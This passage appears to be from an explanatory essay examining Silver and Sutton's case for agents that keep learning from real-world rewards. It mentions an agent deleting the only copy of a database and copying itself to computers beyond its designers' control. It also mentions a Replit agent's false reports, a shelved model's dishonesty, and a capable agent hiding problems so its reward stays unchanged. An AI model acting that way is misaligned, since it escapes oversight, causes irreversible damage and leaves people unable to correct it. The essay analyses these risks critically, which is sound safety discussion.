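Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about agents that keep learning. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, and to receive rewards based on real consequences. A tutoring agent's reward might depend on exam results instead of an expert's opinion of its teaching. They argue that learning only from human data prevents agents from going beyond what people already know. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had created over many years and generated 100 million more.

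"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) acknowledges that agents that learn from their own experience will increase some safety risks. People have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. The paper also describes safety benefits. A fixed system can become unsuited to a changing world, while an agent that keeps learning could adapt, for example by working around broken equipment. It could also notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it.

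Silver and Sutton propose that the reward could change as well. A neural network would combine signals from the world into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. For a fitness goal, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If an agent rewarded for producing paperclips began to worry people, their reactions could change its reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and accept that it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

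This is a good argument when people notice a mistake and can recover from it. Suppose the refund agent gives away $40 ten times a day and the shop's owner notices after a month, when the shop has lost about $12,000. The owner can include the cost of refunds in the reward, and the agent can learn to stop. A fixed agent would continue until someone replaced it. But learning from a mistake comes too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a database or copied itself to computers that its designers don't control.

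The correction also depends on good feedback. The refund agent learned the wrong lesson from customers' reactions to its actions, the kind of signal that Silver and Sutton recommend. Adding the shop's profit to the reward would discourage unnecessary refunds, but too much weight on profit would encourage the agent to refuse refunds that customers are owed. Using feedback to adjust the weights is not enough if every available combination rewards something harmful when an agent pursues it far enough.

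A more capable agent might also predict that people will change its reward when they discover a problem, and hiding the problem would then help it pursue its current goal. Neither the Replit agent's false reports nor the shelved model's dishonesty shows that kind of planning. But even if an agent doesn't plan this way, people who rely on its account of its own actions can't correct mistakes that the account leaves out.

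Silver and Sutton's last safety argument is that physical experience takes time, which may slow down AI systems that improve themselves. A new drug, for example, still needs trials however quickly an AI system designs it. The argument is weaker for agents that work with software, where an action and its result may be only seconds apart. These agents can gather experience much faster than a laboratory can, but they can also do a lot of damage before anyone has time to respond.
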